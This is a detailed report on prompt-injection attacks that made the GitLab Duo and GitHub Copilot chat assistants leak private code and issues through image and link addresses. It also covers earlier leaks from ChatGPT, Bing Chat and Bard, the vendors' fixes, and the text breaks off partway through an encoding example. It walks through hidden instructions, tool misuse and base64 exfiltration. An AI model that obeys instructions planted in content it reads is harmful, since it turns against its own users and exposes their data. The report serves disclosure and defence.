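# Theft of private code through links and images in AI assistants' replies about merge requests: GitLab Duo and GitHub Copilot Chat

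## How a chat reply about code can send data to an outsider

GitLab and GitHub are websites where programmers store public and private code and review one another's changes. Each site has an AI assistant that answers questions about the code on the page. In 2025 the security firm Legit Security disclosed an attack on each assistant, and both attacks worked in broadly the same way. An outsider posts a comment containing a hidden instruction for the assistant on a public project. A developer who has access to private code opens the page and asks the assistant an ordinary question, such as what the proposed change does. The assistant reads the comment along with the rest of the page, follows the instruction, looks up some of the developer's private code and writes it into the reply as image addresses. The developer's browser then tries to load the images, and its requests carry the code to a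 server that the outsider controls. Both companies have since patched the flaws.

### Merge requests and the assistants that read them

A merge request, which GitHub calls a pull request, is a proposal to bring changes from one branch of a project (one parallel version of its code) into another. According to GitLab's *Merge requests*, it holds a description, the code changes with reviewers' remarks, information about automated checks, a comment section and a list of commits (saved sets of changes). GitHub's *About pull requests* explains that the changes can come from a fork, which is a separate copy of the project. A contributor to a public project therefore need not belong to the team that runs it. Outsiders can usually comment as well. GitLab's *Comments and threads* describes a lock that restricts the discussion to project members, which implies that the discussion on a public merge request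 is open until someone sets the lock.

GitLab's assistant, GitLab Duo Chat, ran mainly on Anthropic's Claude models around the time of the attack and opened in a drawer at the side of the page. According to GitLab's documentation for version 17.8, the version at that time, customers with the right subscription could ask about code files, merge requests, commits, issues (entries in a project's list of bugs and tasks) and a few other kinds of item. A user could write "this" to mean the item on the screen, or give the address of another item. A question asked on a public project's page could therefore bring in a merge request from a private project.

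GitHub Copilot Chat is GitHub's counterpart to GitLab Duo. GitHub also offers it in code editors, on phones and on the command line, but the 2025 attack concerned the chat on github.com. According to GitHub's *Application card*, the system combines the user's question with context, such as the current repository (a project's store of code) and the earlier conversation, and sends it all to a large language model, a neural network trained on a vast amount of text. The model produces a response and the site formats it for display. On github.com, the model can also gather material from repositories stored there.

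The assistants have to read text by strangers, because a summary of a merge request is of little use to a reviewer if it ignores the contributor's description and the discussion below it. For Legit Security's *Remote Prompt Injection in GitLab Duo Leads to Source Code Theft*, the researchers planted instructions in merge request descriptions and comments, commit messages, issues and source code, and Duo responded to them in all of these places. The assistants can now draw on more material. GitHub's *Copilot Chat improvements for pull requests* (April 2026) announced that the chat includes comments, file changes, commits and reviews when a user gives it a pull request as context. GitHub's *Copilot Chat brings richer context to pull requests* (June 2026) announced the feature for everyone with a Copilot licence. GitLab's newer Agentic Chat can search for a merge request by its subject, so the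 user doesn't need to give its exact address.

The attack also depends on the assistant's access to private code. Developers want to ask about their own work, much of which is private, and GitLab's issue *Support Merge Requests as context for Duo Chat responses* records that users expected to be able to ask about anything they could already open. In its developer documentation, GitLab set the aim of eventually giving Chat access to every GitLab resource the user can access. GitLab's design rule for the chat forbids its tools from sharing context that the user has no access to. This keeps one customer's code out of another customer's answers, but it doesn't prevent the attack, because the developer who asks the question is allowed to see the private code. The code leaks afterwards, when the browser displays the answer.

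Copilot Chat works the same way. In the experiments behind Legit Security's *CamoLeak*, one account posted the hidden instruction and a different account asked Copilot to explain the pull request. Copilot acted on the instruction with the permissions of the second account, which included access to a private repository inside a private organisation.

### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection, an AI model follows text in material it reads as if that text were an instruction from its user. The programmer Simon Willison named it in 2022 after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which users themselves persuade a model to say something it should refuse to say. In the attacks on Duo and Copilot, the user asks an innocent question and is the victim.

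Security specialists call this kind of attack indirect prompt injection because the attacker has no direct access to the AI system and instead writes something that the system will later process. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains hidden instructions for the recruiter's model to approve the applicant for interview.

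The same article explains why the fix for SQL injection does not work for prompt injection. With a parameterised query, a programmer sends the command and the data to the database separately, so the database can never interpret the data as a command. A language model, by contrast, receives the question, the page and the strangers' comments as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and it only predicts the next token. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix of the kind that parameterised queries can provide for SQL injection.

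Developers wrap each stretch of text in tags that label it as the user's message, the model's own earlier output or material from a tool, and they train models to give each label its proper authority. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes these labels as useful engineering but not a hard security boundary. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) provides experimental evidence on why they fail. The researchers built "role probes", small classifiers that use a model's internal activations to estimate whose text the model is processing. They trained the probes on identical passages inside different tags, so that the probes could learn only the effect of the tag. They then applied the probes to a short conversation about gardening, where style outweighed the tags. Passages in the style of the model's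 own reasoning scored 85% as reasoning with the correct tags and 83% with no tags. When the researchers put the whole conversation inside user tags, those passages still scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text.

Ye and colleagues found the same pattern across several models. They also tried to make an AI agent give away data. Over 1,000 attempts, the attacks succeeded 2% of the time when the probes showed the least confusion about the source of the text, and 70% of the time when they showed the most. An assistant can therefore treat a merge request comment that sounds like a developer's request as if it had a developer's authority, even when the system has labelled the comment correctly.

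A mathematical argument points the same way. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, start from the fact that a model turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, by the same rule whoever wrote the token. Suppose that someone sees only the resulting numbers and must guess whether they came from a trusted or an untrusted source, with both equally likely beforehand. The lowest error rate that any method can reach is

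½ × (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two sources produce identical distributions of numbers and 1 if the distributions do not overlap at all. Words such as "should" and "write" occur in instructions and in data alike, so the distributions overlap, TV is below 1 and some error is unavoidable. For the deeper layers of a model, where each token's numbers also reflect its surroundings, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap instead of deriving it. A critic could press on that step, though the probe experiments suggest that the assumption is realistic.

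They use this and two further steps to prove that no mechanism working solely inside the shared pipeline can guarantee perfect prevention. The theorem still allows for defences that make attacks succeed much less often. It also doesn't cover mechanisms outside the model, such as a separate program that decides which actions to permit. A browser rule about which images to load is also outside the model.

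David C and Willison disagree somewhat about how useful it is to lower an attack's success rate. David C recommends marking outside text as data because it makes attacks harder, but he warns against filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can always find another wording. Willison is harsher on products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, which he calls a failing grade in web security. His standard seems right for a public code-hosting site, where an attacker can keep posting variants until one works.

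### From the reply to the browser's request

A model outputs plain text, which cannot send data anywhere by itself. The risk arises when the chat window formats that text. Assistants write in Markdown, a plain-text notation for headings, links, images and other formatting. The chat window renders the Markdown, meaning that it converts it into HTML, the language of web pages, for the browser to display.

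CommonMark, a specification of Markdown, defines how Markdown converts to HTML. A link is visible text in square brackets followed by an address in round brackets, and it becomes an HTML `<a>` tag. An image has the same form with an exclamation mark in front, and it becomes an `<img>` tag with the address in its `src` attribute. Text that already looks like an HTML tag passes through unchanged, so a model can also produce an image by writing an `<img>` tag directly, unless the site removes the tag.

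The picture itself is not part of the page's HTML. As Kansas State University's *Browser Requests* explains, a browser that meets an `<img>` tag makes an additional request for whatever is at the address in `src`, and that address may belong to a different server from the page. The request has to include the address, and an address has room for data. Take an invented one:

`https://pictures.example/dot.png?d=Zm9vYmFy`

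`pictures.example` is the server and `dot.png` is a file on it. Everything after the question mark is the query string, a list of names and values for the server to use. Websites often use query strings for things like search terms and page numbers. Here the item `d` has the value `Zm9vYmFy`, which is the word "foobar" in an encoding called base64. Whoever runs `pictures.example` can find the address in the server's log and decode the value. The data arrives with the request, so it gets through even if the server sends back a blank or an error message instead of a picture. In the attack on Duo, the value contained changes from a private project.

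The code is encoded because it is full of spaces, line breaks, quotation marks and ampersands, which would break an address or change its meaning. *The Base16, Base32, and Base64 Data Encodings* (Josefsson, 2006) specifies the two methods that the attackers requested in their instructions. Base64 divides every 3 bytes (24 bits) into four groups of 6 bits and writes each group as one of 64 characters. If fewer than 3 bytes are left at the end, equals signs bring the output up to four characters. Base16 writes each half of a byte (4 bits) as a digit or a letter from A to F, which doubles the length, so "foobar" becomes `666F6F626172`. A file of 3,000 bytes, perhaps a hundred short lines of code, becomes 4,000 characters in base64 and 6,000 in base16.

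Base64 is more compact than Base16, but its alphabet includes the plus sign and the slash, and Josefsson notes that the slash can cause problems in web addresses. He defines a variant that replaces the two characters with a hyphen and an underscore. Base16 uses neither character, so it doesn't have this problem. Anyone can reverse either encoding without a key, because neither is encryption. Still, a developer who glanced at the address would be unlikely to recognise the code in it.

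A link can carry the same query string as an image, but the browser requests a link's address only after a click. In one of its early tests on GitHub, Legit Security had Copilot read a private repository, encode the contents in base16 and append them to a link. An attacker who uses links has to tempt the victim to click, and a cautious victim may inspect the address first.

With an image, the reader has no such chance, because the browser requests it without a click. Browsers load images immediately by default, although a page can set them to load lazily, as web.dev's *Browser-level image lazy loading for the web* describes. Lazy loading can postpone the request for an image that is still off the screen, but an image in a chat reply comes into view and loads when the developer reads the answer.

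### The lethal trifecta

In June 2025, a few weeks after the disclosure of the Duo attack, Willison gave the name "lethal trifecta" to the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. Anyone who can put text in front of an assistant with all three could use it to steal that data. Duo and Copilot Chat could read private data through the user's permissions, took in untrusted content from merge requests and comments, and could send data out through the images and links in their replies.

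Removing any one of the capabilities prevents this kind of theft, but how much usefulness the assistant loses depends greatly on which one is removed. An assistant that couldn't read strangers' text could not review outside contributions, and one without access to private data would be useless to a company for its own code. David C's article describes a compromise between these two restrictions, which came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under their rule, when a model processes information from some party, its privileges drop to those of that party. An assistant built this way would lose access to private projects as soon as a stranger's comment entered its context. The attacks would then have had nothing to steal, but developers could no longer ask one question that spans public and private work.

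As a narrower restriction, GitLab lets a project's maintainers exclude specific files, such as those with passwords, from what Duo can use. The company describes these exclusions as "best-effort only" when an agent runs.

Outside images are the easiest thing to give up, since an answer about code rarely needs one. This helps explain why vendors usually fix such flaws by blocking the route data takes out, as Willison observed of the dozens of cases he had collected. But there can be many such routes. Any feature that makes a web request can send data out, whether it loads an image, calls another service or offers a link to click, and each new feature may add another route.

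### Defences between the reply and the network

Four kinds of defence recur in the history of these attacks, and all of them act after the model has written its reply.

A sanitiser is code that removes dangerous HTML before the browser displays it, usually to stop an attacker's scripts from running. GitLab Duo used a sanitiser called DOMPurify, which leaves image tags in place by default.

An allowlist is a list of the domains or addresses that a system permits. The system refuses all others, so nobody has to keep track of which servers belong to attackers.

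With a Content Security Policy (CSP), a website tells the browser which domains it may load images and other content from. The `img-src` directive covers images. The example policy in *The CSP img-src Directive* permits images from the site itself and from `images.example.com`, so the browser blocks an image from `other.example.com` even if the page contains a valid tag for it. Because images cannot run code, CentralCSP's *img src* treats this directive as a control on data leaving the page. A policy that allows images from any host lacks this protection.

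An image proxy is a server that fetches outside images for the reader. The reader's browser contacts only the proxy, so a site with a strict Content Security Policy (CSP) can still show images from elsewhere. GitHub's proxy, Camo, accepts only addresses signed by GitHub. But to fetch an image for the first time, Camo must request it from the outside server, and whoever runs that server can see which image Camo requested.

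## 2023 to 2024: the first leaks through links and images

Researchers knew how to steal data through a chatbot's images almost two years before Legit Security reported its attack on GitLab Duo. The first cases, in 2023, involved general-purpose chatbots. In 2024, the makers of both coding assistants received similar reports. Johann Rehberger, who writes the security blog Embrace The Red, reported a leak in the version of Copilot Chat for a desktop code editor, and a researcher known as joaxcar reported two flaws in GitLab's AI features.

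### ChatGPT, Bing Chat and Google Bard

Roman Samoilenko found the flaw in ChatGPT at the end of March 2023. In his attack, which Willison described in *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version* (2023), a website adds instructions to text that a visitor copies from it. When the visitor pastes the text into ChatGPT, ChatGPT follows the instructions and puts a single-pixel image in its reply, with data from the chat in the image's address.

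Rehberger independently found the same flaw a few days later. The attack in his post *ChatGPT Plugins* (2023) requires no copying and pasting. Plugins were add-ons that let ChatGPT fetch outside material such as web pages and video transcripts, so an attacker could leave the instructions on a page and wait for a plugin to fetch it. ChatGPT then summarised the conversation and put the summary into an image address. In the demonstration, the stolen text included a secret from earlier in the chat.

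He reported the problem, which also affected Microsoft's Bing Chat, to Microsoft on 8 April 2023 and to OpenAI on 9 April. After some discussion, OpenAI told him that displaying images was a feature and that it didn't plan to change it. Microsoft started work on a fix and told him on 15 June that the fix was finished.

In Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat* (2023), Rehberger tested the attack by putting the instruction in the text of a web page, where an outsider could have placed it as a comment or an advertisement. Bing Chat followed the instruction at once and printed a message that the injection had succeeded. Two turns later, it wrote an image whose address held a short summary of the page and the conversation in base64, together with a secret from further down the page. The attack stopped working after Microsoft's fix, and Rehberger found that the site now had a Content Security Policy (CSP)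 that allowed images from only four Microsoft addresses. He thought there might be other changes he couldn't see.

Google's chatbot Bard already had a CSP when Google gave it access to users' email and documents later that year. The policy blocked Rehberger's first attempt because his server was not on its list of allowed addresses. But as he explains in Embrace The Red's *Hacking Google Bard* (2023), the list included every address under `google.com` and `googleusercontent.com`, and Google's Apps Script service lets anyone run small programs at such addresses. He wrote one that copied the query string of each incoming request into his own Google document. The victim's browser allowed the image request, with the data in its query string, because it went to a Google address.

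Rehberger needed ten tries to find a wording that Bard would follow, and he had to include examples of where to put the data in the image address. He reported the flaw on 19 September 2023, and Google confirmed a month later that it had fixed it. The CSP had not changed and Bard still displayed images, so Rehberger guessed that Google was now filtering data out of image addresses.

An allowlist therefore fails if it includes any service that will pass data to an outsider. Other companies have since made the same mistake. For example, Willison (2026) reported that the email assistant Superhuman AI leaked messages because its CSP allowed images from `docs.google.com`, where a Google Form can record the data in a request.

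Slides by Embrace The Red (2023) for a talk that year listed Bing Chat as fixed, Anthropic's Claude as mitigated and ChatGPT as "won't fix". In December, according to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* (2023), the ChatGPT web page began sending each image URL to OpenAI's server for a safety check before displaying the image. The check rejected a URL that contained an email address but let through some images from unknown servers. Rehberger made 36 image URLs, one for each letter and digit, and nine of them loaded. He used two of these to send the word "hi", one letter per request.

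In principle, nine working addresses could encode any message, with each address standing for one symbol. Each request would carry about 3.2 bits (log₂ 9), so a 3,000-byte file would need more than 7,500 images. Rehberger suggested capping the number of images in each reply, which would make the method even slower.

The original attack also still worked in the iPhone app at the time, because the check ran in the web page and the app did not perform it. Rehberger recommended checking on the server instead, so that one fix would protect every app.

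### Copilot Chat in the VS Code editor

VS Code is Microsoft's code editor, which developers install on their own computers. GitHub's Copilot Chat extension for VS Code sent the developer's question and source code to a language model, at that time GPT-4, and displayed the reply as Markdown, including any images.

Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot Chat* (2024) describes how Rehberger put an instruction in a source file comment. When the user asked Copilot about the file, the reply contained an image whose address held names and codes from earlier in the conversation. The editor requested the image without a click, which sent the data to Rehberger's server. A developer could trigger such an attack by opening a stranger's code and asking Copilot to explain it. Rehberger took only chat history in the demonstration, but Willison (2024), in *GitHub Copilot Chat*, noted that the chat also had access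 to private code in the editor.

Rehberger reported the flaw on 25 February 2024. GitHub answered on 6 March that the report was valid and that it was already tracking the problem internally. It confirmed a fix on 12 June, after Rehberger had asked about progress.

Accounts of the fix differ slightly. Rehberger thought the extension no longer displayed Markdown images at all, whereas Willison wrote that GitHub had blocked images from untrusted domains. According to Vulners' *GitHub*, a summary of a report to GitHub about data theft through Copilot, GitHub limited images to trusted domains and added a warning before links open, which supports Willison's account. The summary has no date and doesn't name the reporter, so it may concern a different report. Rehberger's observation fits either account, since an image from his own server would not appear in either case.

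Rehberger attacked Copilot Chat in VS Code, while Legit Security's 2025 attack targeted the chat on github.com. The website's code turns the chat's replies into HTML on github.com, but the extension and the editor do so in VS Code, so a change to one doesn't automatically reach the other. Similarly, OpenAI's check in the ChatGPT web page did not protect the iPhone app. Rehberger's victim had to open a file with the planted text in the editor, whereas on github.com a stranger can post the text on a page that the developer is already reading.

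Images later became a fairly small part of the risk in VS Code, because the extension gained an agent mode that can use tools and write code. GitHub warned in *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* (2025) that an injection could expose access tokens and confidential files, or even run code without the user's consent.

### The first report to GitLab: private text in a link

On 15 March 2024, three weeks after Rehberger wrote to GitHub, joaxcar reported a leak through GitLab Duo Chat. The report went through HackerOne, a platform where companies receive and pay for outside researchers' reports of security flaws. *Prompt injection in combination with markdown links in Duo Chat* (joaxcar, 2024) identified two separate problems: Duo treated the text of issues and comments as part of its instructions, and it would write a link to any website.

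The report contains two demonstrations, both on issues rather than merge requests. The first stole an access token from an internal comment on a public issue. GitLab hides internal comments from people outside the project's team, so the attacker couldn't see it. The attacker added a public comment telling Duo to collect any secrets from the discussion and put them in the address of a link whose visible text offered a full summary. To hide the instructions, joaxcar put them in a collapsible block with an empty title, so readers saw only the closed block.

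The victim then asked Duo about the issue. Duo could read the internal comment because the victim could, and its reply showed the link. When the victim clicked the link, the token went to the owner of the destination server. The same method could also extract a summary of all the internal comments.

The second demonstration took the text of a private issue in a different project, to which the attacker had no access. The planted comment told Duo to use its issue-reading tool on the private issue's address, summarise the issue and put the result in a link. The address that the victim opened contained the private issue's description, which mentioned an administrator's token. The attacker had to know the private issue's address, though in the test it ended in just the number 2. The victim also had to ask Duo two questions, but joaxcar expected that an attacker could avoid this by splitting the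 instructions between two comments.

The injections worked about one time in three, which is why the report rates the attack as highly complex. The low rate protects a project less than it protects a single user, because the comment stays on the page and can affect everyone who asks about the issue. If five developers ask, and each attempt succeeds independently with probability 1/3, the chance that at least one of them sees the link is 1 − (2/3)⁵, or about 87%, though that developer would still have to click it.

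joaxcar considered prompt injection itself hard to prevent and concentrated on the links. The report proposes three changes to the chat window, all of which would act after the model had produced its answer:

- The chat could stop displaying links whose visible text hides the address. A user would then see any address in full, including the data in it.
- The chat could display links only to domains on an allowlist.
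- The chat could warn users before they leave for an outside website, as HackerOne does.

The first change would make answers less convenient to use, since Duo's links to issues and files are often useful. It also relies on the user to notice a suspicious address, which is harder if the attacker encodes the data. An allowlist keeps the useful links and doesn't rely on the user, but Bard's case had already shown that the listed domains need careful checking. GitLab adopted a domain list in 2025.

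Of the three proposals, a warning page depends most on the user's judgement. Google chose one for the AI assistant in Colab, its service for running code in the browser. When Rehberger tested it for Embrace The Red, the warning appeared only for links outside Google's own domains. A link to an Apps Script program, which he had used to collect data from Bard, opened without a warning. A warning before a click also doesn't prevent leaks through images, which load without one. Only the allowlist applies directly to images.

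### The second report to GitLab: text that only the assistant could read

The collapsible block in the first report was still visible on the page, so a suspicious reader could open it. Four weeks later, on 12 April 2024, joaxcar reported a method that left no visible trace.

GitLab's sanitiser removes `<script>` tags and their contents from a comment before the page displays it. GitLab still stores the comment as written, and joaxcar (2024) found in *AI features reads unsanitized content when handling descriptions and comments* that the AI features read this stored version. An attacker could therefore put instructions inside a `<script>` tag, followed by an ordinary sentence, and the assistant would receive both while people saw only the sentence.

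In one demonstration, joaxcar used View Summary, an experimental feature that summarised the discussion on an issue. The demonstration used a hidden instruction to print only an animated GIF from an outside website. The summary displayed the GIF "almost every time", whereas the link attack worked one time in three.

The image test gave GitLab evidence that one of its AI features would display an outside image on a stranger's instruction. The image carried no private data, and joaxcar did not claim that it could. But the link attack had already shown that Duo would write private text into a web address. An attacker who combined the two could steal that text without the victim clicking anything. It is uncertain whether this would have worked in April 2024, because the image test used View Summary and the link test used Duo Chat.

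In another demonstration, the attacker needed no GitLab account. joaxcar emailed a hidden instruction to a project's Service Desk, a GitLab feature that turns incoming emails into issues. The resulting issue looked harmless, but when the victim asked Duo Chat to summarise it, Duo replied that the user had to accept some terms first and gave a link to the attacker's website. This is more convincing than an ordinary phishing email because the message appears as the assistant's own answer.

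joaxcar proposed that the AI features should read only what the user can see. This would not stop prompt injection, as the report acknowledges, but any attack would at least be visible on the page. The protection has limits even so. Text in a collapsed block is technically visible, and few people will open every block before they ask for a summary.

### How GitLab handled the reports

Within weeks of each report, GitLab reserved a number for it in the CVE catalogue, the public list of known software flaws. GCVE's *CVE-2024-3303* (2025) dates the reservation for the first report to 4 April 2024, and MITRE's *Improper Encoding or Escaping of Output in GitLab* (2024) dates the second to 23 April. The fixes took much longer. GitLab (2024) announced the fix for hidden text in September 2024, and GitLab (2025) announced the fix for the leak of private issues in February 2025. The severity scores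 below use CVSS, a scale from 0 to 10.

| | Private text in a link | Hidden text |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 15 March 2024 | 12 April 2024 |
| CVE number reserved | 4 April 2024 | 23 April 2024 |
| Fix released | 12 February 2025 | 25 September 2024 |
| Days from report to fix | 334 | 166 |
| CVE number | CVE-2024-3303 | CVE-2024-4099 |
| GitLab's severity score | 6.4 (medium) | 3.1 (low) |

GitLab thus fixed the less severe flaw first. Its score for the link flaw reflects a high impact on confidentiality, tempered by the difficulty of the attack and the need for the victim's cooperation. The US standards agency NIST considered the attack easier to carry out but saw no risk that it would alter data. NIST's score was 5.7, also medium.

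The low score for hidden text is more open to dispute. GitLab recorded no impact on confidentiality, which fits the two demonstrations, since neither stole anything. But joaxcar had pointed out that hidden text could also deliver the earlier attacks, which did steal private text. CVSS scores each flaw separately, so neither score reflects the danger of combining them.

GitLab's release notes list the flaws but don't describe the code changes. The February fix cannot have blocked every way to leak data through Duo, because GitLab had to restrict links and images again later in 2025. According to Cyber Security News' *GitLab Duo Vulnerability* (2025), Legit Security reported its image attack on 12 February, the day GitLab released that fix. Legit Security had presumably done its testing earlier, so the matching dates don't show whether the fix would have stopped the attack.

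GitLab was under limited pressure to act quickly. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation of either flaw when the CVE entries appeared, and the link attack needed both luck and a click. Still, eleven months is a long delay for a flaw that exposed private issues, especially as the report proposed remedies that did not require solving prompt injection.

### What the vendors could have known by the end of 2024

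GitHub had already fixed an image leak in one of its own products, which gave it good reason to check whether the chat on github.com was safe. The Bard attack was also public, so GitHub could have known that a CSP needs testing against every service at the addresses it allows. By June 2024, Willison's list of earlier cases also included Writer.com, Amazon Q and Google NotebookLM, so it was hard to see the problem as specific to one chatbot.

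GitHub had less opportunity to learn from GitLab's experience. GitLab publishes the details of a flaw 30 days after fixing it, so the report on hidden text became public around late October 2024. The report on links was not due until March 2025.

GitLab itself had more specific warnings, from joaxcar's reports and from its employee Dennis Appelt, who had found a prompt injection in a Duo feature that suggests fixes for security flaws. GitLab (2024) disclosed in August that an attacker could use the injection to run commands in a victim's pipeline, the automated system that builds and tests a project's code. The company therefore knew that planted text could make its AI features act against the user in several ways.

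joaxcar's attacks took the text of issues, but by version 17.8, in early 2025, Duo Chat could also read merge requests and code files, so a leak could now expose source code. That February, Legit Security reported an attack in which Duo put code changes from a private project into an image address. Nobody had demonstrated this on GitLab before, but Samoilenko and Rehberger had published the image technique in spring 2023.

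## February 2025: the attack on GitLab Duo

Omer Mayraz, a researcher at Legit Security, found a way to steal private source code through GitLab Duo without a click from the victim. The link attack that joaxcar had reported in 2024 stole the text of issues and worked only if the victim clicked. Legit Security reported the new attack to GitLab on 12 February 2025 and published it on 22 May, after GitLab patched the chat.

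In the demonstration, a developer asked Duo an ordinary question about an HTML file in a public project's merge request. The file contained encoded instructions from the attacker. Duo followed them and fetched a merge request from a private project for iOS, the iPhone's operating system. It encoded that merge request's code changes and put them in the address of an image in its reply. When the developer's browser requested the image, it sent the changes to the server named in the address.

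### Where Mayraz planted the instructions

Mayraz first planted an instruction in source code, and Duo followed it. Duo also followed instructions he planted in commit messages and in the descriptions and comments of merge requests and issues. According to Legit Security, this worked because Duo analyses everything on the page, including the comments, the description and the code, when it prepares an answer.

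An outsider can add text to most of these places by commenting on a public project or opening a merge request from a fork. The attack doesn't require the maintainers to accept the merge request, because Duo reads the proposed change while they are still reviewing it.

Mayraz hid the instructions from human readers by encoding them in base16, writing them in invisible Unicode characters, or turning them white with KaTeX, a library for displaying mathematical formulas. GitLab's September 2024 fix had dealt with text that the sanitiser removes from the page. White text stays on the page, hidden only by its colour.

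The victim's question could be routine. GitLab's documentation from March 2025 suggests asking "What do the reviewers say about this merge request?", which requires Duo to read the comments. According to GitLab, the chat could also use the title, the description, the changed files and details such as labels. InfoQ (2024) gave the example of a merge request that adds logging to order processing. A reviewer could ask Duo whether the logs cover every error or create a privacy risk, instead of searching the code or waiting for its author to reply. Reviewers who work this way may well ask Duo before reading the change themselves, and so have little chance to notice a strange string in it.

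### How Duo fetched the private merge request

An instruction on a public page could expose private code only because Duo could read more than that page. GitLab had given Duo a tool for reading merge requests, meant for people such as reviewers who want a quick way into a long discussion. GitLab required that an AI judge rate fewer than 20% of the chat's answers as poor (1 or 2 on a scale of 1 to 4). That standard measures the quality of the answers and doesn't test whether the request for a particular merge request came from the user.

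Users could refer to a merge request by its address, which consists of the site, the owner's name, the project's name, a fixed piece of text and a number, in that order.

Mayraz used this feature in the planted text, which Willison quoted on his blog. He called Duo by name, gave it the address of merge request number 1 in a private project, named the reading tool, and asked Duo to explain the merge request as part of its answer. He added that it was a nice merge request and needed Duo's help. The tool was meant for explaining a merge request at a given address, so this would have been a normal request if the victim had made it.

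Duo acted with the victim's permissions, so GitLab gave it the contents of the private merge request. The attacker would have got an error page at the merge request's address, but did not have to bypass GitLab's access checks.

Duo fetched the lines that a merge request adds or removes, not the whole project. Those lines can still reveal a lot, particularly if they introduce a new feature or fix a security flaw. GitLab's documentation for version 17.6 lists code files among the items that users could refer to by URL, so an attacker might have been able to request a complete file in the same way. Legit Security demonstrated the theft only with a merge request.

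### HTML in a reply that is still arriving

Once the private code was in Duo's context, Mayraz needed a way to send it out. He had already got Duo to display links to harmful websites, using instructions disguised as Unicode characters inside a web address in the source code. He then noticed that Duo's replies appeared line by line, and that the style of a word sometimes changed as more text arrived. The browser was evidently converting the Markdown to HTML before it had the complete reply.

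This made him wonder whether the visible text of a link could contain raw HTML, and whether the browser would render it before a sanitiser could remove it. After trying various wordings, he got an image tag into the page.

GitLab's *The Banzai pipeline and parsing* explains that the backend, the part of GitLab that runs on the company's or customer's servers, usually converts all Markdown to HTML. There, GitLab can sanitise the text thoroughly and hide references to items that the reader isn't allowed to see. But a chat reply takes several seconds to write, and users want to start reading at once.

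According to GitLab's *feat(DuoChat): Add default markdown renderer for streaming messages*, the browser converts the partial text it has received while a chat reply is streaming in. When the reply is complete, the chat uses HTML from the backend instead.

The browser can parse a half-finished reply incorrectly. A Markdown code block usually starts and ends with a line of three backticks. GitLab's developers noticed that if a block was unfinished, a code comment starting with `#`, which Markdown uses for headings, might appear as a large heading. They concluded that they needn't worry, because their converter follows CommonMark, which treats an unclosed code block as running to the end of the text. The same rule keeps an image tag inside an unfinished code block harmless, since the browser shows it as code.

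Streaming alone can't have made Mayraz's image tag active. Legit Security argues that streaming makes a tag dangerous if the tag arrives before a code block starts or outside one, but under CommonMark, a tag outside a code block is also active HTML in a finished document.

Because the reply was streamed, the browser displayed its own version, and requested any images in it, before the backend's version was ready. Even if the backend had then removed the image, the browser would already have sent the request. Legit Security does not report whether the image was still in the final version.

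### Why the sanitiser kept the image

No script ran in the attack, and the chat did sanitise the reply, but the sanitiser, DOMPurify, let the image through. Some accounts attribute the leak to streaming alone. One of them, *GitLab Duo Vulnerability*, also says that HTML in a reply could "be executed on the user's browser", which misleadingly suggests that the attacker could run a program in the page.

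DOMPurify's main purpose is to prevent cross-site scripting (XSS), an attack in which an outsider's script runs inside a trusted page and can act there as the user. The documentation for version 3.2.4 gives an example that shows how narrow this purpose is. The input is an image tag with an `onerror` attribute, which contains a script for the browser to run if the image fails to load. DOMPurify returns this:

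`<img src="x">`

The script is gone, but the image and its address remain. This is the correct result for preventing XSS, but it doesn't prevent exfiltration, because the browser will still request whatever address is in `src`.

The same is true of other tags. By default, DOMPurify works from a long list of permitted HTML tags and an empty list of forbidden ones. The permitted tags include three that can send data to another website:

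| Tag | DOMPurify's default | When the browser sends a request |
|---|---|---|
| `<img>` | Keeps it | When it displays the image |
| `<form>` | Keeps it | When the user submits the form |
| `<a>` | Keeps it | When the user clicks the link |
| `<script>` | Removes it | Never, since the tag is gone |

Mayraz chose the image because it was the only one of the three that required nothing further from the victim.

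DOMPurify's default is reasonable for the comments and articles on many websites. If a stranger posts an image in a comment, its address can contain only what the stranger already knew. The stranger may learn that someone has viewed the page, which is a small loss of privacy. In the attack on Duo, a model with the victim's private code in its context wrote the address. A sanitiser cannot distinguish the resulting tag from a harmless one, because nothing in the tag marks the characters in the address as secret.

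According to its documentation, DOMPurify permits links to any resource that doesn't cause XSS. Its developers point out that websites often need more than protection against XSS, and they supply sample code for stricter uses. One sample redirects every outgoing link through the website's own proxy. A much longer one is meant to cover every way a page can make a request, including six HTML attributes and addresses in style sheets.

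GitLab could have blocked this attack more easily by using a single DOMPurify setting to remove image tags, but users would have lost all images in Duo's replies. The later version 3.4.11 has the same default, and DOMPurify gives the same example for it, so any website that uses the library to display a model's replies still has to add its own rule about images.

The attack would have worked without the streaming display. If the browser had waited for the complete reply, converted it and passed it to DOMPurify with the same settings, DOMPurify would still have kept the image, and the request would have gone out a few seconds later. If GitLab had kept the streaming display but removed images from outside websites, the browser would not have sent the request.

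DOMPurify's settings were therefore the more important cause, although waiting for the backend's version might also have helped if the backend's sanitiser was stricter about images. In April 2025, GitLab instead patched the problem by adding a check on the addresses of links in Duo's replies (GitLab, 2025).

Mayraz may not even have needed raw HTML. CommonMark converts a Markdown image into the same `<img>` tag, which DOMPurify would also have kept. Legit Security does not describe testing an ordinary Markdown image in Duo Chat, so it is unclear whether something else in the chat would have blocked it.

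### How the code fitted into an image address

In the planted text, Mayraz asked Duo to encode the code change in base64, add the result to an address on Legit Security's website and put the complete address in the image's `src` attribute. He used a placeholder for the address and, at the end, reminded Duo to replace it with the real one. He may have included the reminder because models sometimes copy a template without filling it in.

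A small example shows what the encoding does. Developers write many iOS apps in the language Swift, in which the word `let` introduces a constant. Its three letters are three bytes, with the values 108, 101 and 116. In binary, they are

`01101100 01100101 01110100`

Base64 divides the same 24 bits into four groups of six:

`011011 000110 010101 110100`

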